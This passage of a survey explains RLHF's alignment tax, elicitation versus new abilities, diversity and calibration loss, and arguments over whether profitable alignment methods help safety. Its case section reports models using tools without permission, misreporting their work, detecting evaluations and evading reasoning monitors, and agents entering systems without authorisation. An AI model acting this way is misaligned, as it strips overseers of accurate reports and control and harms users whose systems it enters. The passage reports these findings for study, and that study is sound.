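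Losses may also occur where a test differs from the training data. Yuan suggests that training on long answers hurt sorting most because it requires a single short label. The evidence for this is mixed. Extraction also had no matching examples in the preference data, yet its scores held up, while scores on the tool task fell slightly despite matching examples. The damage to sorting also went beyond format, since by the end of training the models gave an invalid label to 11 per cent of queries and a valid but wrong label to 26 per cent. Yuan did not measure how well each task's format matched the training data, and treats the explanation as a hypothesis.

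The studies disagree partly because they use different baselines. Sun and colleagues subtract a model's score after safety training from its score before. *SAVeR²* (2026) also uses the model before safety training as the baseline for its tax on reasoning. This comparison shows whether the model lost an ability it had. OpenAI instead compared its model with one that had received the same amount of other training, which shows what a developer gives up by using part of the computing to train conduct. A model could score higher than it did before this training and still score lower than it would have with the other training.

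### Reducing the tax

Researchers have tried to reduce the capability loss from alignment at several stages of training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds synthetic data about AI behaviour to the pretraining text and reports what appears to be a marginal effect on general capabilities. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists remedies for reasoning models, including specially built safety datasets and freezing the parameters most important for reasoning.

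Sun and colleagues change the direction of each training step. Training normally follows the gradient, which shows how to adjust the parameters to reduce the loss fastest. A step that makes a model safer may also push the parameters in a direction that damages another ability. To find such directions, the researchers compute gradients on a few hundred examples of helpful and truthful answers. They then remove from the safety gradient g any part that lies along those directions:

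new gradient = g − U(Uᵀg),

where the columns of U are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the gradients for the abilities to protect. In a model with only two parameters, suppose the safety gradient is (3, 4) and the protected direction is (1, 0). The method removes the 3 and leaves (0, 4), so the step still improves safety without moving along the protected direction. This works only approximately, because the directions change as the model learns. The researchers therefore recompute them every 5 steps for DPO and every 30 for imitation.

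The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B after imitation and DPO. Merging, one of the alternatives, averages the model's parameters from before and after safety training.

| Training | StrongREJECT | IFEval | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8 | 64.3 | 73.5 | 34.2 |
| Ordinary safety training | 95.5 | 51.9 | 72.1 | 31.0 |
| With general data | 73.2 | 56.9 | 70.9 | 28.5 |
| With merging | 73.4 | 60.4 | 72.9 | 31.1 |
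| With adjusted gradients | 97.1 | 64.0 | 70.6 | 31.3 |

The method restored almost all of the lost IFEval score without weakening the safety gain. The score on MMLU, which tests exam knowledge, was 1.5 points lower than after ordinary safety training. On Llama, the method recovered about 60 per cent of the IFEval loss, raising the score from 43.3 to 57.7, but the safety score on StrongREJECT fell from 99.9 to 94.5.

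Small differences in these scores may not mean much. When the team varied the number of examples used to find each protected direction from 50 to 200, Qwen's IFEval score ranged from 61.2 to 64.3 with no clear trend. The choice of examples matters more, because the method mainly protects the abilities they represent. Using only helpful examples did little to prevent the drop on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, while using truthful examples prevented most of it.

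The method reduces the loss in performance but makes training by imitation take about 60 per cent longer. This stage took 1 hour 49 minutes without the method, 2 hours 56 minutes with it, and 4 hours 5 minutes when the team mixed in general data.

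## What the reward model adds: new abilities or easier use of old ones

In 2022 OpenAI suggested that its training on human feedback "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. Much of the later evidence fits this idea, known as elicitation. For example, the training raised the scores of Anthropic's large models on tests without worked examples in the prompt, but their scores on tests with worked examples stayed about the same. A user who asks a question once cannot tell whether training taught the model an ability or made an existing one reliable. To find out, researchers have to measure how often the model already gave the right answer before the training.

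### Why comparisons can teach more than examples

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) point out in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* that people may find it easier and faster to rank answers to a complex task than to write good ones. A reward model can therefore learn from its labellers to recognise better answers than they could write themselves.

Comparisons also contain information about bad answers. Training on a demonstration raises the probability of its tokens and lowers the probability of all the others. It pushes each alternative down in proportion to how probable it was, regardless of how bad it is. If a model gives a harmless synonym a probability of 20 per cent and a false word 2 per cent, training pushes the synonym down ten times as hard. A comparison that rejects the false answer trains the model against the error directly. This may be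 why, in the Olmo 3 experiment, imitating the preferred answers made the model worse but pairing them with poorer ones made it better.

Reinforcement learning also has the advantage of correcting the model on its own outputs, whereas imitation only trains it to continue human text. Srivastava and Aggarwal note that this mismatch between training and use can hurt performance on tasks with many reasoning steps, such as mathematics and code. Reinforcement learning samples whole answers, so it can reward those that recover from early mistakes.

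It is harder to establish whether these advantages justify the labour and computing they require. OpenAI's project on summarising books comes closest to a test with equal resources. Its labellers could make 10,000 comparisons in roughly the time they needed to write 3,300 summaries. The model trained on 10,000 summaries and 10,000 comparisons therefore required about two thirds as much labour as the model trained on 20,000 summaries, and clearly outperformed it. This estimate excludes computing. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, noted that the literature still had no comprehensive comparison of how RLHF and supervised fine-tuning improve with scale.

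Kirk and colleagues compared the methods more closely, though not with equal resources. They trained summarisers from a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, an open model from Meta, using the posts and comparisons from OpenAI's 2020 Reddit project. For instruction following, they used existing models built on the same base. They used GPT-4 to judge each output against a reference answer.

GPT-4 rated summaries from best-of-16 sampling highest, those from RLHF second and those from the supervised model alone last. The order was the same on Reddit posts and on news articles, which were not in the training data. Best-of-16 uses the reward model to pick from 16 of the supervised model's attempts and leaves the model itself unchanged. The supervised model could therefore already write, within 16 attempts, summaries that GPT-4 rated at least as highly as the RLHF policy's. This is strong evidence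 that, at least for summaries, the reward model elicited an ability the supervised model already had.

In the instruction-following tests, RLHF did better than best-of-16 on all three sets of prompts. This could reflect new abilities, but it could also be because best-of-16 can make an answer at most 16 times as probable, while reinforcement learning has no such limit. RLHF's advantage over supervised fine-tuning held up best on requests with several steps, which were the least like the training data. Kirk and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why RLHF models do so well with real users, whose requests often differ from anything in training. But when the summarisation models were tested on news instead of Reddit posts, performance fell by about the same amount for all the methods.

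The RLHF policies had the advantage of extra data and compute. But the supervised instruction model had learned from answers by text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with a reward model. The supervised model therefore already had some of the benefit of human preferences, even though it was meant to do without them.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

The mathematics of the KL penalty gives elicitation a more exact meaning. For a single prompt, training looks for the policy π that maximises

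Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y)),

where the sums run over all possible outputs y. Written out in full, the formula for the best policy is

π*(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) over all outputs, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check that no other policy does better, solve for the reward, as DPO does. Substituting the result, r(y) = β log(π*(y) / π₀(y)) + β log Z, into the objective leaves

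β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The policy affects only the second term. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π*.

Suppose that a model gives a good answer 1 per cent of the time, that good answers score 3 points more than the others, and that β is 0.5. The formula multiplies the weight of the good answers by e^(3/0.5), or about 403, which takes it from 0.01 to 4.03. The weight of the others stays at 0.99, so the new probability of a good answer is

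4.03 / (4.03 + 0.99) = 0.80.

The table repeats the calculation for other starting points and for a penalty half as strong.

| Probability of a good answer before training | After, β = 0.5 | After, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 80% | 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 29% | 99% |
| 0.01% | 4% | 94% |
| 1 in a million | 0.04% | 14% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Language models almost never give an output a probability of exactly zero, so the last row seldom applies, and the formula doesn't sharply separate old abilities from new ones. With the weaker penalty, an answer the model would have given once in ten thousand attempts becomes its usual one.

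Real training runs can fall well short of this optimum. The formula assumes that training has weighed every possible output, but a real run learns only from the outputs it samples. If a model solves a problem once in ten thousand tries on average, and training samples eight attempts, the chance of getting a success to learn from is about 0.08 per cent.

Real training can also go further than the formula suggests. The formula treats each prompt separately, but a network uses the same parameters for all of them, so practice on one problem can improve its answers to another. If a model gets each step of a ten-step problem right 30 per cent of the time, it will solve the whole problem about 6 times in a million (0.3¹⁰), too rarely to learn from. If training on shorter problems raises its success at each step to 90 per cent, it will solve the long problem 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰). The model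 can then solve a problem it almost never solved before, without having learned any new kind of step.

A developer can also repeat the process with the trained policy as the new starting model. With the same reward, two rounds at β = 0.5 have the same effect as one round at β = 0.25, so a KL penalty limits only how far the policy moves in each round.

### Exams and a thousand examples

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known evidence that human feedback adds little ability. OpenAI gave GPT-4 exams written for people, including school tests and a simulated bar exam. On the multiple-choice questions, the base model and the RLHF version did equally well on average. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's exam abilities came mainly from pretraining and that RLHF had no significant effect on them.

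This is good evidence about knowledge, but multiple-choice questions leave little for human feedback to improve. The answer is a single letter, so it hardly matters whether the model can organise an explanation or keep to a word limit. Gains on some exams could also have offset losses on others, leaving the average equal. In the report's comparison on open-ended requests, people preferred GPT-4's answers to GPT-3.5's on 70 per cent of prompts. The two models differ in much more than their human feedback, so that figure does not isolate what the feedback added.

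In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) made a broader claim, the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which style or format to use with people. If so, a small number of examples should be enough to align a model. The team fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 prompts and answers, with no reward model and no reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers compared its answers to 300 new prompts with those of other systems. They rated the model's answer as equal or better in 65 per cent of comparisons with text-davinci-003, 58 per cent with Google's Bard, 46 per cent with Anthropic's Claude and 43 per cent with GPT-4.

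These figures count ties in LIMA's favour, so crowdworkers strictly preferred GPT-4's answer 57 per cent of the time. The systems also had different base models, so LIMA may have done well against text-davinci-003 because its base model was better, and lost to GPT-4 because its base model was worse. To measure what a reward model adds, Zhou and colleagues would have had to also train the same LLaMA model with one.

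Human preferences also helped to choose LIMA's examples, though LIMA used no learned preference model. Four hundred of the 1,000 came from Stack Exchange, where the team relied on the votes of thousands of people. It took high-scoring questions and the top answer to each, if that answer had a score of at least 10.

A forum post, *MetaAI*, calls the LIMA paper misleading. *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, a comment in the same discussion, objects that Zhou and colleagues reported no benchmark results in the paper, and argues that a small set of examples is not sufficient. The complaint about benchmarks seems fair, because people comparing two answers to a request for a travel plan may reward a confident, well-organised reply without noticing weaker reasoning. LIMA does show that a strong base model needs few examples to learn to answer like an assistant, but it falls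 well short of showing that further training could teach the model nothing else.

### One attempt against many

Most research on whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities has used verifiable rewards, which allow a more precise test because a program can check hundreds of attempts at the same problem. The results apply to preference rewards only by analogy, since an answer key and a learned reward model can push a policy in quite different directions.

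Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each attempt, the chance is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Training can raise a model's score when it gets one attempt at each problem but lower it when it gets many. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5 per cent of the time. Its average score is 5 per cent with one attempt at each, and nearly 100 per cent with 128, because it will almost certainly solve both at least once. If training raises its success rate to 90 per cent on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second, its score rises to 45 per cent with one attempt and falls to 50 per cent with 128.

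Yue and colleagues found this pattern in models with up to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, programming and image problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the models they were trained from overtook them when both were given enough attempts. In mathematics, this usually took tens or hundreds of attempts. The starting models were base models for mathematics and instruction-tuned models for code and images. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version with 128 attempts. In another run, training raised the success rate with one attempt on the training problems from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, but the success rate with 256 attempts fell steadily.

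A model that makes hundreds of attempts at a math problem might reach the right answer by luck, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest problems each model had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The results for code were similar, and programs that pass a full set of tests are even less likely to be lucky guesses.

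Yue and colleagues also measured how likely the base model was to produce the trained model's solutions. In the two problems they checked, the solutions were typical of the base model's output. They concluded that the training had made existing solutions more frequent without adding new ones.

Imitation did better on this measure. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning performed well above its base model across the range of attempts allowed. Demonstrations from a stronger teacher can contain methods the student would never have found, whereas a reward can only reinforce or discourage what the student tries. The advantages of training on comparisons rather than examples therefore depend on how capable the writer of the examples is.

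*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters. Training corrected its answers to 29 GSM8K problems. The original model solved all 29 at least once when sampled 64 times on each. These were easy cases, though, since the original model was right in almost a quarter of single attempts.

### Evidence for new abilities

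Yue and colleagues left open whether longer training or better exploration would change the result. Zhang, Neubig and Yue tested this in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), using models small enough that they could control everything the models had learned. They pretrained a 100-million-parameter model on artificial arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations, set in places such as zoos and schools. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on problems of different lengths, and counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

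On problems of the lengths seen in pretraining, reinforcement learning raised success with one attempt but not with 128, as Yue and colleagues had found. But when the team trained on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve only occasionally, success with 128 attempts rose on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, where the base model had almost always failed. The largest gain was 42 per cent. The gains disappeared when the training problems were too easy or far too hard.

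Zhang and colleagues argue that the two sets of findings are compatible. Standard mathematics and programming tests cover material that pretraining has already taught well, so there is little new to learn. New abilities appear when pretraining has left room for improvement and the training problems are at the edge of what the model can do. Pretraining still has to supply the basics. In another experiment, reinforcement learning transferred the model's skills to a new setting when 1 per cent of the pretraining data came from that setting, but not when the share was 0.1 per cent or zero.

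The base model in these experiments could already perform every operation it needed, and the training taught it to chain more of them together. Whether this is a new ability depends partly on the definition, but it counts as one by pass@128, and most people would call it one if they watched a model go from almost never solving a kind of problem to solving it often. Whether the result carries over from artificial arithmetic to large models trained on internet data is less certain.

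Other work supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum (a planned order of problems) can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model. It emphasizes success with many attempts, because a gain with one attempt alone would mean that training had mainly shifted probability among solutions the model could already find. *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (2025) found that reinforcement learning raised pass@k in a 1.5-billion-parameter model that could run code, while supervised fine-tuning hardly changed the upper limit. The gain was largest with few attempts, a pattern that elicitation would also produce.

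Longer training seems to matter as well. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* found that short runs mostly improved answer format, while sustained training added a modest gain in reasoning. It also identified a small set of internal features that the model relied on for arithmetic. Activating them directly in the base model recovered only a small part of the improvement, so the training had done more than activate them. The review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) still calls the debate unresolved, but suggests that the answer depends on how close a task is to the limit of the base model's ability.

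If new abilities require long training, a reward model trained on preferences is probably worse than an answer key at producing them. Long training moves the policy far from its starting point, where a learned reward is less accurate. The labellers must also be able to recognise the new ability. An answer key can reward a correct proof that no labeller would follow, but a reward model trained on their choices may well score it below a wrong proof that looks familiar.

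### Less variety and worse calibration

Making good answers more probable makes other answers less probable, including some good ones. Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts and measured how much the summaries differed in wording, meaning and logic. The RLHF policy's summaries were much more alike in wording and meaning than the supervised model's. The two models' summaries did not differ meaningfully in logical variety, which the team measured by how often sentences contradicted or implied each other.

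The policy's summaries of different posts were also slightly more alike, which suggests that it favoured a particular style whatever the input. Best-of-16 sampling used the same reward model but did not have this effect, so reinforcement learning seems to be the cause. Initial tests on instruction following found no meaningful loss of diversity, but the researchers suspect that their measures do not work well on longer answers.

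The formula for the best policy shows how variety can disappear even when the reward model is accurate. Suppose two summaries are equally probable at first and their scores differ by 0.25. Under the Bradley–Terry model, labellers would choose the higher-scoring one only 56 per cent of the time. But at β = 0.05, the value Kirk and colleagues used, the formula makes that summary e⁵, or 148, times as probable as the other, so the model writes it in 99 of 100 cases. Shapira and colleagues cite research that likewise treats the loss of diversity as built into this kind of training rather than a fault in how developers carry it out.

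By the same formula, a stronger KL penalty should preserve more variety. When Kirk and colleagues tried one, performance fell as expected, but the diversity of summaries for a given post fell too. Similarly, when Yue and colleagues added a small KL penalty to training with verifiable rewards, success with one attempt was about the same as without it, but success with 128 attempts was much lower. Neither result has a clear explanation, and both suggest that real runs can end up far from the theoretical optimum.

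Later researchers have tried to restore diversity in other ways. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes one attempt that replaced the KL divergence with other measures of distance, which improved diversity but somewhat reduced alignment. Another attempt added measures of variety to the reward so that a model searching for harmful prompts would find more kinds. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* found that supervised fine-tuning and reward-based training affect diversity differently, depending on whether one measures the model's next-token predictions or the complete texts it generates. Some of the narrowing people notice in chatbots may therefore have begun before training with a reward model.

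Training on rewards can also damage calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. *RLHF Deciphered* notes that pretrained models are often well calibrated and that RLHF can shift their probabilities towards answers that were already likely. Suppose a base model gives one answer a probability of 70 per cent and another 30 per cent, and the likelier answer is right in 70 per cent of such cases. If the likelier answer scores 1 point more and β is 0.5, the formula raises its probability to about 95 per cent. That answer is still right only 70 per cent of the time, so the model is now overconfident.

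### When reliability counts as ability

For someone who asks once and uses the answer, elicitation is a gain in capability in any sense that matters to her. In the worked example, training raised the chance of a good answer from 1 to 80 per cent. With the untrained model, she would need about 160 attempts for an 80 per cent chance of getting at least one good answer, and she would still have to recognise it. A programmer with a reliable set of tests can pick it out automatically, but a patient asking about a symptom can't, so having the right answer somewhere among the 160 helps her very little.

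The case is stronger still for an agent, a model that carries out a task through a series of actions. If a task takes 20 steps and any mistake ruins it, an agent that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time will finish about 1 per cent of its tasks. At 95 per cent per step, it will finish 36 per cent. Training that only makes existing skills more reliable can therefore turn an agent that almost always fails into a useful one. But if the agent can check its work and undo mistakes, it can try several approaches, and a loss of diversity then does more harm because the agent may keep repeating a plan that doesn't work.

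Someone forecasting the risks of AI has to consider both how often a model succeeds in a single attempt and whether it succeeds in many. An attacker who can generate and test thousands of outputs may already be able to get what he wants from a base model. For that threat, success over many attempts is the better guide, and elicitation adds less new danger than the improvement in single attempts suggests. An attacker who cannot tell a working plan from a plausible failure gains much more from reliability, and so does an agent acting without supervision. A forecaster who tests a base model only once or twice on each task could miss both kinds of threat, especially if a thousand examples are enough to make a model far more usable, as LIMA claims. Even the base model's score over many attempts is not a safe upper limit on what it could do after further training, because Zhang and colleagues trained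 a model to solve problems that it had almost never solved in 128 tries.

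## Two verdicts on alignment methods that improve products

Training that makes a model's skills more reliable also makes the model easier to sell. Some people in AI safety see this as an advantage of RLHF, because companies that care little about alignment will still adopt a method that improves their products. Others object that better products attract money for building more powerful AI before anyone has learned to control it. The two sides can agree on how much RLHF improved summaries and chatbots and still disagree about whether alignment researchers should have developed it.

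### The argument from adoption

The argument for these methods starts from competition. A company that spends time or money on a safety measure its rivals skip will be slower or more expensive than they are. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, a guide to assessing existential risks from AI, write that competitive pressure can lead teams to cut corners on safety, and that designers are more likely to include safety features that cost less. A method with a high alignment tax may therefore go unused however well it works. If a method improves a product enough to cover its cost, companies will adopt it for commercial reasons, and its safety benefits will spread with it.

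On this view, a weak method that everyone uses can do more good than a strong one that few can afford. Suppose an expensive method prevents 80 per cent of a model's harmful outputs, but only companies with a quarter of the market use it. It then prevents 20 per cent of all harmful outputs. A profitable method that every company uses would prevent more, even if it stopped only 30 per cent of each model's harmful outputs.

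*The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 forum post, goes further and describes an outcome better than a tax of zero, in which the properties that make a system aligned also make it more capable. The post assumes that the economic incentives to build more powerful AI are too strong to resist, so the realistic aim is to make the safe way of building it the competitive way too. Its ideal is a technique that eliminates existential risk and improves capabilities so much that anyone trying to build AGI would have to use it.

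RLHF is the post's main example. It makes leading models less toxic, less dangerous and better at their tasks. All the leading labs use it to some degree, probably because they have to compete rather than because they fear a catastrophe. InstructGPT, which was much more useful to customers than GPT-3, fits this account. The post's other example is OpenAI's o1, a series of models that reason at length before answering. The post credits o1's gains in both ability and safety to rewards for each step of reasoning, but a commenter pointed out that OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied training o1 this way.

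The post also reports a survey of more than a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers. About 70 per cent disagreed that nobody should do alignment research that has some probability of also advancing capabilities, and about 65 per cent disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals. Respondents had expected their colleagues to be more hostile to capabilities work than they turned out to be. Most of the group, then, would not rule out alignment research just because it might advance capabilities. This is weak evidence that the benefits of RLHF outweighed its side effects, because a researcher can accept "some probability" of advancing capabilities and still think that RLHF advanced them too much.

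### A release stopped by misalignment

If alignment is part of what makes a product good, a badly aligned model should be hard to sell. OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is a recent example. OpenAI had released its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, earlier that month. The launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, presented that model as both the smartest and the best aligned in the world, so OpenAI evidently expected alignment to appeal to customers. OpenAI also reported that GPT-6 Astra was much more robust to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safety training, than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

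The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due in October. It was expected to be a major improvement, especially at tasks done without human help, according to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope or for how it told users about its work (The Citizen, *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws as FTC opens probe*). According to Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026), it tried to use a tool or service without proper permission in one task, and tests found it more likely to mislead users about what it had and had not done.

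Both faults would matter to a paying customer. A firm can hardly give an agent access to its accounts if the agent may open systems without permission and then misreport what it did. In this case safety and market requirements largely coincided, and OpenAI gave up a planned launch because the model did not meet them.

However, the fault seems to have come partly from an attempt to make the model more useful. According to Origo, OpenAI had designed it to work more independently and not to give up easily when it met an obstacle. The persistence that helps a model get past a broken web page does harm when the obstacle is a missing permission. Jain herself said that with safety and alignment "there's always a trade-off", according to The Blaze's *OpenAI cancels its latest chatbot* (2026). OpenAI probably had concerns besides its customers, too. The Citizen reports that agents built on its models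 had entered US government websites and an Australian health database without authorisation, and that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating several AI companies. The news reports do not trace the fault to a particular stage of training, so the case is evidence about alignment and sales in general, not about reward models.

After a short delay, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, describing it as its most capable model for complex professional projects, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The company had also briefly paused training of its most capable systems, and resumed after cutting off their internet access. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave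 out known obstacles when reporting its work.

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 for two faults, one of which was poor reporting. The new model reports slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale. It may still be much better than GPT-6.1, since OpenAI compared it only with Astra. But by holding back one model and releasing the other, OpenAI seems to be aiming for an acceptable level of alignment. Competition may push companies to reach that level without giving them much reason to go beyond it.

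### The argument from timing

The unfavourable argument accepts that RLHF makes individual systems safer. It holds that a method can do this and still leave the world in more danger, because what matters is whether people solve the remaining problems before dangerous systems arrive. The available margin is

margin = time until dangerous capability − time until a solution.

Suppose that dangerous systems are 10 years away and a way to control them is 12 years away, leaving two years of danger. Now suppose an alignment method saves a year of safety research but brings dangerous systems forward by 18 months. They arrive after 8.5 years and the solution after 11, so the method makes things worse overall by extending the dangerous period to two and a half years, even though it speeds up safety research.

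This is a question of differential progress, or how fast safety advances relative to capability. *The case for a negative alignment tax* appeals to the same idea, quoting the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who recommended slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that reduce existential risk. Hendrycks and Mazeika apply the idea to AI research. They warn that naive attempts to advance safety can backfire, and ask researchers to improve the balance between safety and general capabilities. They use the term "capabilities externality" for a gain in capability that is a side effect of safety work. The term comes from economics, where an externality is an effect on people outside a transaction, such as pollution from a factory.

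RLHF looks poor by this standard. Critics have said that researchers meant it as a basic method to make harder alignment work possible, but that its effects on capability became more prominent than its effects on safety, a shift they call "capabilities capture."

Timing is not the only way in which a useful method can add to risk. Hendrycks and Mazeika break risk down as

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability,

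where the multiplication signs stand loosely for interaction. Alignment training reduces the hazard that each system poses, but a better product also has more users, which increases exposure. If the profitable method in the earlier example prevents 30 per cent of harmful outputs and also raises use by half, the total number of harmful outputs rises slightly, since 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05. Use would have to grow by more than 43 per cent to cancel the benefit.

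This trade-off may be a good one for ordinary harms, because the product's benefits grow with its use. It is much worse for a catastrophe that cannot be undone. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that if people lost control of a powerful AI system, they might have no ability to cope.

Developers also compare the pace of capabilities with that of safety. When OpenAI paused some work on its models in August 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasts the pause with Anthropic's insistence, days earlier, that its own safety measures were solid enough for it not to slow down. The pause shows that a company will sometimes accept a delay that its main rival does not, so competition does not always prevent safety measures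 that slow a company's work.

GPT-6.2 Astra illustrates the critics' worry. It scored mostly the same as GPT-6 Astra on alignment evaluations, but it was the first model OpenAI released that met the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement. thezvi argues that similar scores mean safety is falling behind, because he expects the challenge to grow and the evaluations to become more misleading.

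### Do safety tests measure anything besides capability?

If scores on a safety benchmark rise and fall with general ability, a developer can report progress on safety after only training a larger model. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) named this practice in *Safetywashing* and tested how easily popular safety benchmarks allow it.

They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of ability, including MMLU, HellaSwag and GSM8K, and rescaled each test so that its scores had the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. A model's capability score is

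capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂,

where each z is its rescaled score on one test and each w is that test's weight. This single number captured about 71 per cent of the variation in the chat models' results.

For each safety benchmark, the researchers then calculated the rank correlation between the safety scores and the capability scores. If there are no ties, this is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

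where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models have the same order on both measures, except that the top two change places and so do the bottom two. Then Σd² = 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. A value of 1 means that the two orders are identical, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other.

The table gives some of the results. Higher scores always mean safer behaviour, so a negative correlation means that more capable models tended to do worse.

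| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Good answers in conversation, as judged by a language model | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against another model | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
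| Calibration error on MMLU | Confidence that matches accuracy | 0.20 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting the prompts | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues call correlations below 0.4 low. For comparison, they note that scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance tests, have a correlation of 0.815. The capability tests in their own data had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another.

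MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena measure whether people will prefer an answer, which is also what a reward model is trained to predict. Scores on both track capability closely, so a better score on either is poor evidence of progress on safety in particular. Ren and colleagues call the two correlations high even by the standards of capability tests, although the figure for Chatbot Arena is a little below the average for those tests. That figure is also imprecise, since a rough 95 per cent interval would run from 0.3 to 0.8 if all 26 models had Arena scores.

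Preference training is unlikely to be the main reason sycophancy got worse as models became more capable, because the correlation was almost the same among base models, at −0.66.

These correlations compare different models, so they cannot show what RLHF does to any one of them. Ren and colleagues give a parallel from their work on calibration. The Brier score, a common measure of how good a model's probabilities are, mixes calibration with accuracy. Its correlation with accuracy across chat models is 0.96, so it is badly misleading for comparing their calibration. But the score may isolate the improvement quite well when it is used on a single model before and after an attempt to improve calibration. Similarly, MT-Bench may mostly reflect size and pretraining when it ranks 26 models, but if one model's score rises after RLHF, its size cannot be the reason. To judge whether RLHF shifts the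 balance towards safety, researchers would have to train the same model with and without it and compare the changes in safety with the changes in ability.

Supporters of the adoption argument might also welcome a high correlation between safety and capability, since they hope the two will rise together. Ren and colleagues reply that a safety property that correlates with capability will probably improve anyway as models grow, so safety researchers should work on problems that growth will not solve. They also deny that overall risk falls when some safety scores rise with capability, because more capable models also have more knowledge that is useful for weapons.

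The results may depend on the models and tests of 2024, and Ren and colleagues recommend checking the correlations again as training methods change. In OpenAI's 2026 study of beneficial traits, the alignment evaluations had an average correlation of only about 0.11 with one another, which gives some reason to expect a different pattern. If every evaluation had a correlation of 0.8 with general ability, that alone would normally produce correlations of about 0.64 between them. The comparison is loose because OpenAI tested only its own models, which may have differed less in ability than the 26 in the earlier work.

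### Whether the alignment lasts

The adoption argument holds only if the alignment that RLHF spreads is worth having. Its supporters do not claim that RLHF is enough, and *The case for a negative alignment tax* concedes that it probably will not work for much more advanced systems. One commenter argued that RLHF makes matters worse even now, because it trains a model to avoid actions that people can recognise as bad, so the remaining failures are the ones people miss. The commenter wrote that if companies also prefer RLHF because it is profitable, that is a huge alignment tax rather than a negative one.

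The reply was that the fair comparison is with the same models without RLHF. Those models might explain to anyone who asked how to make anthrax or build a bomb, which the trained ones do not do by default. This is a good answer about misuse, where the bad output is easy to see, but it does not answer the objection about hidden failures, which matter more as systems get better at hiding them. In its report on GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted by thezvi, OpenAI found more signs than before that the model could tell when it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. These findings do not show that RLHF was the cause, but they make good behaviour under observation weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

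### Whether time matters more than adoption

Adoption of alignment methods matters most if people already know how to make AI safe but companies will not pay for it. If nobody knows how, spreading today's methods helps less and time for research is worth more.

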